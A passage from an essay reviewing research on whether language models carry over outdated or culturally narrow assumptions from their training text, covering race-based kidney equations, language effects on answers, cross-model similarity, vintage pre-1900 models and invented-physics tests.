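A tester can partly avoid the answer-key problem by choosing an assumption that a field has officially withdrawn. With an answer key written after the withdrawal, the tester can catch a model applying an assumption that earlier keys would have marked correct. The tester also knows when the standard changed. The older books and articles remain in the training text, so they are a likely source if a model still applies the assumption.

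Kidney medicine offers a clear example. Doctors assess the kidneys by their glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which measures how well they filter the blood. It is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the equation that became standard in the United States after 2009 is

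GFR = 141 × (*S*/0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.159 [if Black],

where *S* is the creatinine level. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney disease institute, also gives the versions for women and for lower creatinine levels.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the equation estimates a GFR of 54 if he is not Black and 63 if he is. Doctors treat a value below 60 as a sign of moderate or worse kidney disease, so the same blood test result could count as disease in a non-Black man but not in a Black man. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* reports that dropping the multiplier from the 2009 equation would put 981,038 more Black American adults in the disease category.

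Researchers derived the multiplier statistically from patients whose GFR they had measured, but a belief about muscle mass had already made it seem reasonable. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces the practice to a 1999 equation, whose developers wrote that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Once the adjustment was part of a formula, laboratories could apply it without anyone restating or defending that belief. In this respect it resembles the invisible assumptions Kuhn described, although it is only a small part of medical practice.

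In September 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race, as the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) announced. For the same kind of patient, NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* gives it as

GFR = 142 × (*S*/0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ.

The 60-year-old man's estimate is now 58, whatever his race.

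The change was partly a judgement about fairness, and it did not make every estimate more accurate. According to NIDDK, the new equation underestimates GFR by about 4% on average in Black people and overestimates it by about 4% in everyone else. The evidence also depends on which patients researchers study. In Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45, *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* found that the 2009 equation overestimated GFR by an average of 3.1 with the multiplier and underestimated it by 1.7 without it. A model that applies the multiplier therefore departs from the profession's current standard, but its estimate is not always further from a patient's true GFR.

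### Do models still apply the multiplier?

Early chatbots repeated race-based formulas. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude on nine questions, each asked five times. When asked how to calculate GFR, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race even though the question had not mentioned it. Some answers justified this with the claim about muscle mass. Yet every chatbot correctly denied that white people have larger brains than Black people. Post-training may have taught the models to reject a notorious racist claim but not a less familiar one built into a formula.

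Those results show what the chatbots wrote about the calculation, but not how much race changed their estimates for patients. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, creatinine levels and sexes, each described as Black or White. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate each patient's GFR, then fitted an equation of the same form as the official one to each model's answers. Taking logarithms turns the equation's multiplications into additions, so ordinary linear regression can find the multiplier that each model appears to use for Black patients.

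| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Average GFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| 2021 equation | none | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

GPT-4's multiplier almost exactly matches the withdrawn one, although its estimates were about 15% higher on average than those from the 2009 equation. It reproduced the adjustment for race, apparently without working through the whole formula. Claude's multiplier was larger, which Han and colleagues suggest may reflect a stronger racial bias. Claude may instead have drawn on the kidney equation used before 2009, which had a multiplier of 1.212. Gemini made almost no adjustment for race, so training on medical text does not make the adjustment inevitable.

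The method seems able to extract meaningful patterns from such answers. In a separate experiment on heart disease, Han and colleagues fitted an equation to GPT-4's risk estimates for imaginary patients. The equation ranked the risks of 357,113 real people in a British health study slightly more accurately than a standard clinical tool did.

The kidney results are weaker evidence of a lasting inheritance for GPT-4 than for Claude. OpenAI reported in 2023 that most of GPT-4's pretraining text ended in September 2021, the month the equation officially changed, so the model may have seen little about the new one. That explanation is much less plausible for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2024. The study helps to show how a withdrawn assumption can persist, but all three models are now old, so it cannot establish that the latest models still apply it.

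Lung function can test whether the kidney adjustment was part of a wider set of beliefs about race. Doctors long adjusted lung measurements for race too, so a model that had absorbed the general idea that Black and White bodies need different standards should adjust its estimates for both organs. GPT-4 estimated the total volume of air a person can breathe out as 162 millilitres lower for Black women than for similar White women, but only 13 millilitres lower for Black men. Healthy adults breathe out several litres, so the difference for men is negligible. If GPT-4's kidney multiplier was similar for both sexes, it applied nearly the full multiplier to Black men while barely adjusting their lung estimates.

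GPT-4's statements about lung capacity also differed from its estimates. When Omiye and colleagues asked it about lung capacity in 2023, one answer put normal values for Black men and women 10–15% below those for White people. Both studies used versions of GPT-4 from mid-2023, so later changes to the model are unlikely to explain the mismatch. The uneven results suggest that GPT-4 learned several separate formulas rather than one connected view of race and the body.

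Later models have shown related problems. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found that OpenAI's o3-mini misrepresented the racial distribution of patients in 78% of the medical conditions tested, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 89%. The earlier figure for GPT-4 was 67%. Both newer models overrepresented Black patients in conditions stereotypically linked with Black people, such as sarcoidosis. This exaggerates an association but doesn't show that either model would use the old kidney equation.

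### Do old medical standards usually persist?

The kidney multiplier might be an unusual case, since models have also learned a great deal about current practice. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found outdated medical knowledge in all eight models it tested and traced some of it to their training text. But *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models answered questions about current guidelines far more accurately than questions about earlier ones. When a question named the year of an old guideline, their accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current version.

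Both findings can be true, because the questions with past dates tested whether a model could recall the old recommendation for a given year, not which recommendation it gives by default. A model may usually fail that test and still sometimes offer the old recommendation when nobody has asked for it. The low scores are, however, evidence against the idea that older literature influences models more than newer literature because there is more of it.

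Outdated reasons would be better evidence of an inherited framework than outdated recommendations. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes answers about cancer treatment in which a model supports a superseded recommendation with evidence that met earlier clinical standards. These answers show that the model kept an old conclusion and its justification, but not that it kept the old standard of evidence. To show that, a tester would have to find the model applying the standard to treatments the old guideline never discussed.

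Even an up-to-date answer key can contain assumptions that are hard to see. In 2022, an international group published equations for predicting lung function that average across racial groups, and the main American and European lung societies now recommend them for everyone. In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) examined what this averaging implies about the lower average lung function of Black Americans. They found that the new predictions for Black patients had moved about 62% of the way from the old values for Black patients to those for White patients.

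In effect, the new equations treat 62% of the difference as the result of harmful conditions such as pollution and dangerous work, and the rest as normal. Their developers did not set out to estimate this share, and the true share could be higher or lower. A model that follows the new equations makes the same assumption, and a test based on current guidelines would mark it correct.

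## What do models assume where there is no agreed answer?

The economics and kidney tests marked models against published answers, but many assumptions have no agreed answer. Scholars have not settled whether a person is mainly a separate individual or part of a community, and rival schools of sociology disagree about what makes a study good. For these assumptions, a tester can only compare a model's default behavior with its behavior under other prompts or in other languages, or with the behavior of other companies' models.

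### What the picture of a tree leaves out

*Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes assumptions about value from assumptions about what exists, which philosophers call ontology. When a model draws trees, for example, a critic concerned with value might ask why the landscape is never Iranian, while one concerned with ontology would ask whether a tree includes its roots and the fungi that connect it to other trees.

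The researchers asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then added "I'm from Iran", and then made the request in Persian. The pictures differed in style, but each showed an isolated trunk under a half-circle of branches, with no visible roots. A prompt that began by stating that everything in the world is connected changed what the picture showed.

The pictures illustrate the idea well but are weak evidence for it. Haghighi and colleagues tried only one nationality and show one picture for each prompt. Roots are also underground, so most photographs of trees leave them out. A model that had learned only how people usually picture trees would leave them out too, and could still list roots if asked in words what a tree consists of.

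Their questions to four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard) are more informative. When asked what a human is, GPT-4 and Bard gave several definitions, including biological and cultural ones, but all of them started from a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western views. In answers to the other questions, none of the chatbots treated humans as anything other than biological individuals. The researchers also asked what view of reality a person would form by memorising all the training text. The chatbots mostly listed Western traditions, such as humanism and rationalism, and rarely labelled them Western. They often grouped other traditions under broad labels such as "African ontologies".

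Haghighi and colleagues conclude that diverse views in the training text stay largely hidden unless a user asks for them, and that more diverse training text may therefore not solve the problem. The earlier arithmetic on majorities supports this, since a minority tradition can gain a larger share of the text and still be missing from the answers.

However, many people asked in English what a human is would also start with a biological individual, and the researchers collected no human answers for comparison. They asked each chatbot each of their 14 questions only once, and they chose the questions they found most revealing after a long exploratory conversation with GPT-3.5. They describe the exercise as a way to bring assumptions to light, not as an audit. The chatbots are also several generations old, so their answers are weak evidence about the defaults of current models.

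Some assumptions come from the software around a model. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulation in which a language model controls 25 characters. The program selects each character's memories by how recent, relevant and important they are. Its developers gave breakfast as an example of an unimportant event and a breakup as an important one. The program does not include dreams, which matter a great deal in some traditions. The characters would therefore ignore dreams whatever the model had learned about them. A tester who studied only the characters' behaviour could easily attribute this to the training text rather than the program's design.

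### Can a prompt make a model partisan?

Sociology allows a more systematic test, because its rival schools publish articles that a model can evaluate. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026) asked ChatGPT 5 for pairs of sociological paradigms whose followers would consider each other's work worthless, and got eight. One pair was positivism, which holds that science can measure social facts objectively, and postmodernism, which holds that there is no neutral standpoint. Another was Marxist sociology and the school of Pierre Bourdieu, which treats culture and status as important in their own right.

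ChatGPT 5 also wrote the database searches that found articles for each paradigm, 1,490 in all. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each article's title and abstract from one to four stars, using the instructions that British universities' research assessors followed in 2021. It scored every article five times in each of five roles:

- a neutral assessor;
- a follower of the article's own paradigm;
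- a follower of that paradigm who also opposed its rival;
- a follower of the rival paradigm;
- a follower of the rival who also opposed the article's paradigm.

Models told to follow a paradigm scored its articles slightly higher than the neutral assessor did, and lowered their scores for the rival paradigm's articles by more. In 14 of the 16 paradigms, the lowest average score came from the model told both to follow the rival paradigm and to oppose the article's own. Part of that drop may be unrelated to paradigms, because models told to oppose the rival also gave lower scores than expected to articles from their own side. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that telling a model it opposes something may lower its scores in general.

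Letting ChatGPT choose the paradigms caused more serious problems. Thelwall and colleagues did this deliberately, to make sure that the model had information about the schools it had to represent. But one of the pairs, "residual" functionalism against a "conflict/critical paradigm", does not seem to be a recognised division in sociology. When Thelwall checked 200 of the articles without seeing their labels, only 66% belonged to the paradigm that ChatGPT's search had assigned them to, and almost a quarter belonged to its rival. This method also cannot test schools that the model leaves out, which may be the ones its defaults neglect most. ChatGPT left out world-systems theory, for example, which has a place in a standard handbook of sociological theory.

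A second study fixed many of these faults. The researchers reduced the list to five pairs of paradigms, checked them against the literature and rewrote the searches, which raised the share of correctly assigned articles to 87%. They also stopped naming the paradigms in the prompts. Instead, they told the model only that it held a certain belief, such as that science can objectively measure social facts. In the partisan version, they added that it valued the opposite belief less. In a test on 3,940 articles, seven of the ten paradigms got their lowest average score from the model prompted as a partisan of the rival paradigm.

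The clearest case was interpretivism, which studies the meanings people give to their everyday interactions. The positivist assessor scored interpretivist articles substantially lower than the neutral and interpretivist assessors did. But assessors on the cultural side did not mark down Marxist or materialist feminist articles. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned that cultural sociologists still accept arguments about money and work. If so, it had learned how particular schools regard each other, and was not just marking down any approach described negatively in the prompt.

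These results show that a short description of a belief can change how a model judges research, not just the vocabulary it borrows from a school of thought. But Thelwall and colleagues found no written assessment that justified a low score by saying the article belonged to the wrong paradigm. One assessment criticised a lack of "comprehensive empirical analysis", which may treat a positivist standard as if everyone shared it, although the researchers call this reading speculation.

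The study was not designed to show which school the model favours by default, and Thelwall and colleagues say that it does not reveal an existing bias. But the results suggest that GPT-4o-mini is not a positivist by default, because the neutral assessor did not mark interpretivist work down as much as the positivist one did. In the first study too, the neutral assessor usually gave the two sides similar scores. A milder preference could still exist, because a model playing a positivist may be harsher than real positivists are, and because GPT-4o-mini gives most articles three stars whatever their merits. Equal averages would also be unfair if one side's articles were better. Comparing the neutral scores with those of a mixed panel of sociologists would help to show whether the model has a preference.

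### Does the language of the prompt change the framework?

A user can also change a model's assumptions unintentionally by writing in another language. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in English and Chinese. The models rated statements about loyalty to a group, judged whether a person's behaviour came from personality or circumstances, and solved logic puzzles (MIT Sloan, *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*). Their answers put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese, and more on the individual and formal logic in English. The language also affected GPT's advice on choosing an insurance slogan, which leaned towards "Your family's future" in Chinese and "Your future" in English.

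Several connected tendencies changed together, which looks like a change of framework. But Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tried to reproduce the result with eight newer models and more questions, and found almost no overall effect of language. GPT's answers differed by language in two of the four main experiments, and most of the other models showed a difference in one or none.

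Sun and Wang's study does not clearly refute Lu and colleagues' findings. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang had to write their own. They also asked the models to justify each answer, which may have changed the answers. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction moved English answers towards the Chinese pattern, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have removed the difference they were looking for.

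*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng et al., 2026) reports mixed results from eight tasks, each run 100 times per model and language. The models were slightly more likely to explain behaviour by the group or situation when prompted in Chinese, with an average rating of 3.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.93 in English. In another task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians more often pair things by their relationship (seagull and sky), and Americans by category (seagull and dog). The models' average score for relational pairing was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04).

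That average combines two large and opposite effects. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, so the combined averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English. Switching from English to Chinese moved GPT-4o's score in the direction Lu and colleagues would predict, and moved ERNIE's about as far the other way. If Chinese text carried a single way of thinking that any model would pick up, ERNIE, which a Chinese company built, should have moved in the same direction as GPT-4o.

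Measured answers may also change because of the language itself. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared human-written English picture captions with professional Japanese translations of them. The balance between captions classed as holistic and as analytic shifted by about 13% on average, although no model had written them and the translators were supposed to preserve their meaning. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' political scores varied by language, but could not fully separate this variation from the effect of the questionnaire's wording.

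*Clash of Languages* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, asked 11 models in 16 languages to write for, against and neutrally about 14 political and social topics. The language of the prompt made about three times as much difference as the choice of model. Its effect depended on the topic, in a similar way across models, and almost no language shifted answers in one general direction across topics. Even so, 88% of the variation was between answers from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mostly because the prompts framed the question differently.

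A pattern that varies by topic could still reflect a framework, since a coherent political outlook can be left-wing on wages and conservative on family life. But it does rule out the idea that each language shifts a model's answers left or right by a fixed amount. The most likely cause is that the text in each language discusses each topic differently. For example, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in training data. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In this case, a government had filtered the text, which affected answers to questions about China, not the models' reasoning in general.

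The prompt's language seems to barely affect models' answers on some tasks. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models score the historical power of states and societies, and found that translating the prompts had little effect. The models often reasoned in English anyway, so a prompt in another language may not bring in that language's assumptions at all.

Testers need to look at more than one kind of answer, because a model's advice can vary more between languages than its assessment of the problem. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o rated a friend's depression from a description of their state of mind. The rating was nearly the same in English (68.2) and Chinese (66.7), but its rating of how likely it was to recommend a therapist fell from 81.2 in English to 72.3 in Chinese. This could reflect different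 assumptions about whether therapy is the normal response to distress, but a tester would have to find the same difference in questions about, say, grief or marriage to show that it belongs to a wider framework.

### Why do different companies' models answer alike?

If models from rival companies share a default, they may all have inherited it from the same human writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how alike models are on 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. The similarity of two answers with embeddings **a** and **b** is then

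cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 and shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our".

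That last comparison makes the similarity look more remarkable than it is, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used answers from 43 of the original models to find a better baseline. They chose pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower averages between models are about what different ideas would produce. A single model's repeated answers still showed a real effect, with similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as in the pairs with different ideas.

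Counting the ideas in models' answers gives stronger evidence that the answers are similar. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. Among the 43 older models, the figure was 90.2%. Kuhn counted shared analogies among a field's commitments, but the river is not a paradigm, because a common metaphor does not determine what counts as evidence. Two models could also make all the same assumptions while explaining a recession in different words.

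An obvious explanation for the river is that models learn from shared human text, where it has been a common metaphor for time since Heraclitus, about 2,500 years ago. Post-training and low sampling temperatures may have made models choose it more often than people do, but checking this requires knowing how often people choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

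The other explanation is that models learn from one another's outputs, which developers use as training examples and which now also appear on the web. This does happen. For example, Claude helped to post-train talkie. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination by model-written text as possible causes of the similarity, but they tested neither. The shared phrases about phone cases fit both explanations, since human advertisers also reuse the same phrases.

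Models that don't share outputs could still agree because their post-training was similar. Hu and colleagues asked models how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. In English, ERNIE gave calm, positive feelings the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a relentlessly positive assistant, but did not test a version from before that training.

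On the present evidence, shared human text is the better explanation for commonplace ideas such as the river, and for the way models from different companies vary together across 16 languages. Training on one another's outputs could produce the second pattern only if it also passed on the differences between languages. Such training would explain more if models shared phrases or opinions that are rare in human writing. A vintage model, trained on text from before 1931, could help separate the two explanations because that text contains no model outputs. If talkie, before its post-training, chose the river about as often as its modern twin, human writing would be enough to explain the preference.

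Whichever explanation is right, models can still produce the alternatives. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% across 12 topics, including love and silence. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompts mainly spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models already produced.

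The similarity between models also affects how researchers should test for inherited assumptions. Lee and colleagues took their economics labels from a vote of four models. If those models learned from the same text or from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four economists who reached their answers separately, and the vote would not reveal an assumption that all four models share.

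## Can a model reject an assumption it was trained on?

A tester can find an assumption that every model shares by showing a model evidence that the assumption cannot explain. According to Kuhn, scientists first try to explain such evidence away, and a model that has inherited a framework can be expected to do the same.

It is sometimes right to explain an anomaly away. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also shifted slightly more than Newton's laws allowed, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, notes that scientists were too confident in Newton's laws to question them. But Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the shift. To tell a reasonable defence of a theory from a stubborn one, a tester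 needs anomalies whose explanation the tester knows but the model does not, which rules out asking a modern model about Mercury.

Some researchers expect models to handle anomalies better than people do. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, writes that AI systems are "free from the confirmation biases that lead entire communities to miss promising directions". Jeannot cites no test of this claim, which contradicts the inheritance hypothesis, and also calls AI's ability to produce paradigm shifts unproven.

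### A model from before relativity

Hla built the vintage model GPT-1900 (2026) for this kind of test, with 3.3 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens of training text from before 1900. Hla then described to the model the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, and asked it which assumption of classical physics had failed. One example is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Dim ultraviolet light can do this when bright red light cannot, which makes little sense if light is a continuous wave that carries more energy the brighter it is.

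Before any modern post-training, the model assigned higher probabilities to classical ideas than to modern ones, and further training on physics texts seemed to widen the gap. The inheritance hypothesis predicts this result. However, a language model assigns a low probability to any unfamiliar wording, so the gap may show only that the modern ideas were rare in the model's training data.

Later versions did better. Hla rewarded one of them, described in the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, for working out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain an observation. Some later versions said that light comes in separate parts, which resembles Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect. But when asked why gravity bends light, they answered that gravity acts on a medium. That answer keeps the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves,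 and gives it a new property. The scientists Kuhn describes defended phlogiston similarly, by giving it negative weight.

Hla does not regard these answers as a clear rediscovery of modern physics. The model is small, the judge was lenient, and modern AI helped to tutor the later versions. The prompts also listed the assumptions that the model might doubt. This is the most serious problem, because the model could pick an assumption from the list without having to identify it independently. Training also rewarded the model for finding fault with classical physics, so it might do so even when classical physics explains an observation well. A fair test would include some such observations.

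The idea that light comes in parts could also have come from the training text. Leakage is a risk for every vintage model. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version of GPT-1900 "includes some post-1900 data". According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics models were built on further training with physics texts from before 1905, not 1900. The card for a sibling model, mhla's *GPT-1905*, notes that text from before 1905 covers Planck's early work, which already divided energy into discrete amounts. Hla has since trained a stricter version on physics texts from before 1900 only. But even a perfect cutoff at 1900 would not exclude Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles, so the model could be repeating an old idea that physicists had dropped.

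### Worlds with different laws

Invented worlds avoid leakage because no text gives the answer. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described three worlds in everyday language and asked three modern models to work out their laws. In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv* instead of *F* = *ma*). In another, the Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The third follows Aristotle's physics, which would have appeared in the models' training data mostly as an example of a mistake.

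Each trial had four steps, and the model began each step in a new session with only its own earlier answers. It inferred rules from 10 to 12 observations, restated them precisely, used them to predict new situations, and reviewed its work for errors. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy" so that the model could not just recite textbook physics. To pass, a model had to get the rules, the restatement and every prediction right. In the *F* = *mv* and Aristotelian worlds, it also had to organise its rules well. The table shows how many of five trials each model passed.

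| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotelian | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals understate how well Claude and GPT-5.5 dropped Newton's law in the *F* = *mv* world. Both inferred the right rules in all five trials without being told which familiar law to give up. Their failures came later, when Claude restated a rule incorrectly or GPT-5.5 organised the rules badly. Gemini went back to *F* = *ma* in four of its five trials, although the observations described a block that moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it.

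In the Aristotelian world, modern physics affected Claude's answers more subtly. Claude once predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air. Zhang counted this as an error because Aristotle held that a vacuum is impossible, but a model may not be able to infer this from everyday observations. Some other failures also reflect strict marking. Claude lost marks for calling some bodies "denser" and for promising not to assume that a feather falls like an iron ball, although these remarks show only that it knew modern physics, not that it relied on it.

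The Decay World gives better evidence that old assumptions persist. All 60 of the models' numerical predictions there had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong amount, which Zhang traces to standard physics. Most often, the model had assumed that the decay applied to energy and calculated everything else from that. For example, if the width of a spring's swing shrinks by 1% per second, a 10 cm swing falls to about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. A real spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so a model that applied the 1% loss to energy would predict about 6.1 cm. A model can therefore describe the new law correctly and still calculate with the old one, and a tester who only asked it to state the law would miss the error.

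The models also often missed their own errors. In 30 trials they made at least one mistake before the final review, and in 22 of those they reported none in the review. This could mean that they didn't recognize the familiar assumptions they were making, but they missed other kinds of mistakes too, so poor self-checking is a simpler explanation. Five trials per model are too few to show which model is best at setting standard physics aside.

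Models do much better when the tester tells them what the answer must satisfy. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) gave 14 models abstract puzzles with an obvious default solution, then added conditions that excluded it. In the simplest puzzle, the model has to fill in a hidden set between two known ones, and the default is a set with one element. The added conditions limit the hidden set to three elements and require an operation that changes the set, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves the links to the known sets unchanged. No operation can change a set with one element, so the only solution has three elements, one that stays in place and two that swap.

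Across 13,300 answers to puzzles with such conditions, the models gave the excluded default only once. On the main group of puzzles, three of the models gave the default in 106 of 108 answers when the conditions were missing, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 when they were present, so they clearly had a default and could abandon it. But Shi and colleagues supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, while Zhang's models had to infer from observations that a familiar law had failed. Newton's laws are also backed by a large literature that the puzzles lack, which may have made the puzzles' defaults easier to give up.

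### Can a new axiom come from old text?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot produce the founding assumptions of a new theory because they lack abduction, the kind of inference that proposes a new explanation for a surprising result. In Zahavy's view, they have mastered induction, which finds a general pattern in many cases, and are quickly mastering deduction, which derives consequences from premises.

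Zahavy's main example is Einstein's equivalence principle, which says that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Someone in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have found this principle by induction, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data. A program that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and might have added a hypothetical planet like Vulcan instead of rebuilding the geometry of space. Einstein could not have deduced the principle either, because it was one of his premises. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity if it were given that premise and Einstein's other assumptions.

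Zahavy concludes that Einstein relied on imagined bodily experience, such as the feeling of falling, and that a model trained on text has nothing comparable. This is the weakest step in Zahavy's argument. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that bodies have helped people to form scientific ideas but argues that not every reasoner needs one. One of Farmer's exceptions is recognising that two separately developed ideas describe the same thing, and the equivalence principle may be an example.

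Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, also reject the need for a body, but still think that language models lack something essential. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in discrete amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate an infinite amount of energy. Balani and Panda argue that Planck could not tolerate this result, and that a system will invent a new axiom only if its errors become costly enough to force a change. They write the condition as

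∂*E*_cost/∂*ε* > 0,

which means that the physical cost of a computation, *E*_cost, must rise with the error *ε* in its result. A language model with fixed parameters doesn't meet the condition, because a wrong answer costs it no more computation than a right one.

As evidence, Balani and Panda cite an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved all the familiar problems but only 17% of the most unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about the next token barely changed. This suggests that the model could not tell when a problem was beyond its ability, which fits Zhang's finding that related models were poor at reviewing their own work. Balani and Panda did not test whether the model could propose a new axiom, so the result does not show that it never could. Their condition leaves out training, in which errors do change a model, and tools such as proof checkers, which can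 give a model feedback when an attempt fails.

Planck's work is also a doubtful example of an intolerable error forcing a new axiom. He already had a formula that fitted the measurements, as Balani and Panda acknowledge, and he was looking for a way to derive it. Physicists started calling the infinite energy a "catastrophe" only about a decade later.

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sorted discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They found AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none yet of the third. They attribute this partly to researchers having mostly built AI systems to make accurate predictions. The lack of new frameworks is therefore only weak evidence that models can't create them.

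### What models overturned in mathematics

Both versions of the argument are about the physical sciences. Zahavy tailored the proposal about simulated experience to them, and Balani and Panda explicitly make no claim about mathematics or computer science. But the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the broader view, held by many people, that a model trained on text can only recombine ideas already accepted in that text.

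In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model refuted two assumptions on which theoretical computer scientists had built a subfield. The first concerns the 3SUM problem, deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Simple methods take about *n*² steps, and the assumption, called the 3SUM hypothesis, was that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. The second was that no method could lower the exponent below 3 by any fixed amount for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of *n* points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

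The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, *n*² is only about 1% larger than *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹², and the new method may carry overheads that cancel the difference. The theoretical effect is much greater. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu) had listed the two assumptions among the three main hypotheses of fine-grained complexity, the study of how fast computers can solve particular problems. Researchers in the field often showed that a problem was hard by proving that a faster solution to it would also give a faster solution to 3SUM or shortest paths. They did this, for example, for measuring how much two tree-shaped structures differ. Those proofs remain valid, but they no longer give a reason to think the exponents for those problems can't be lowered.

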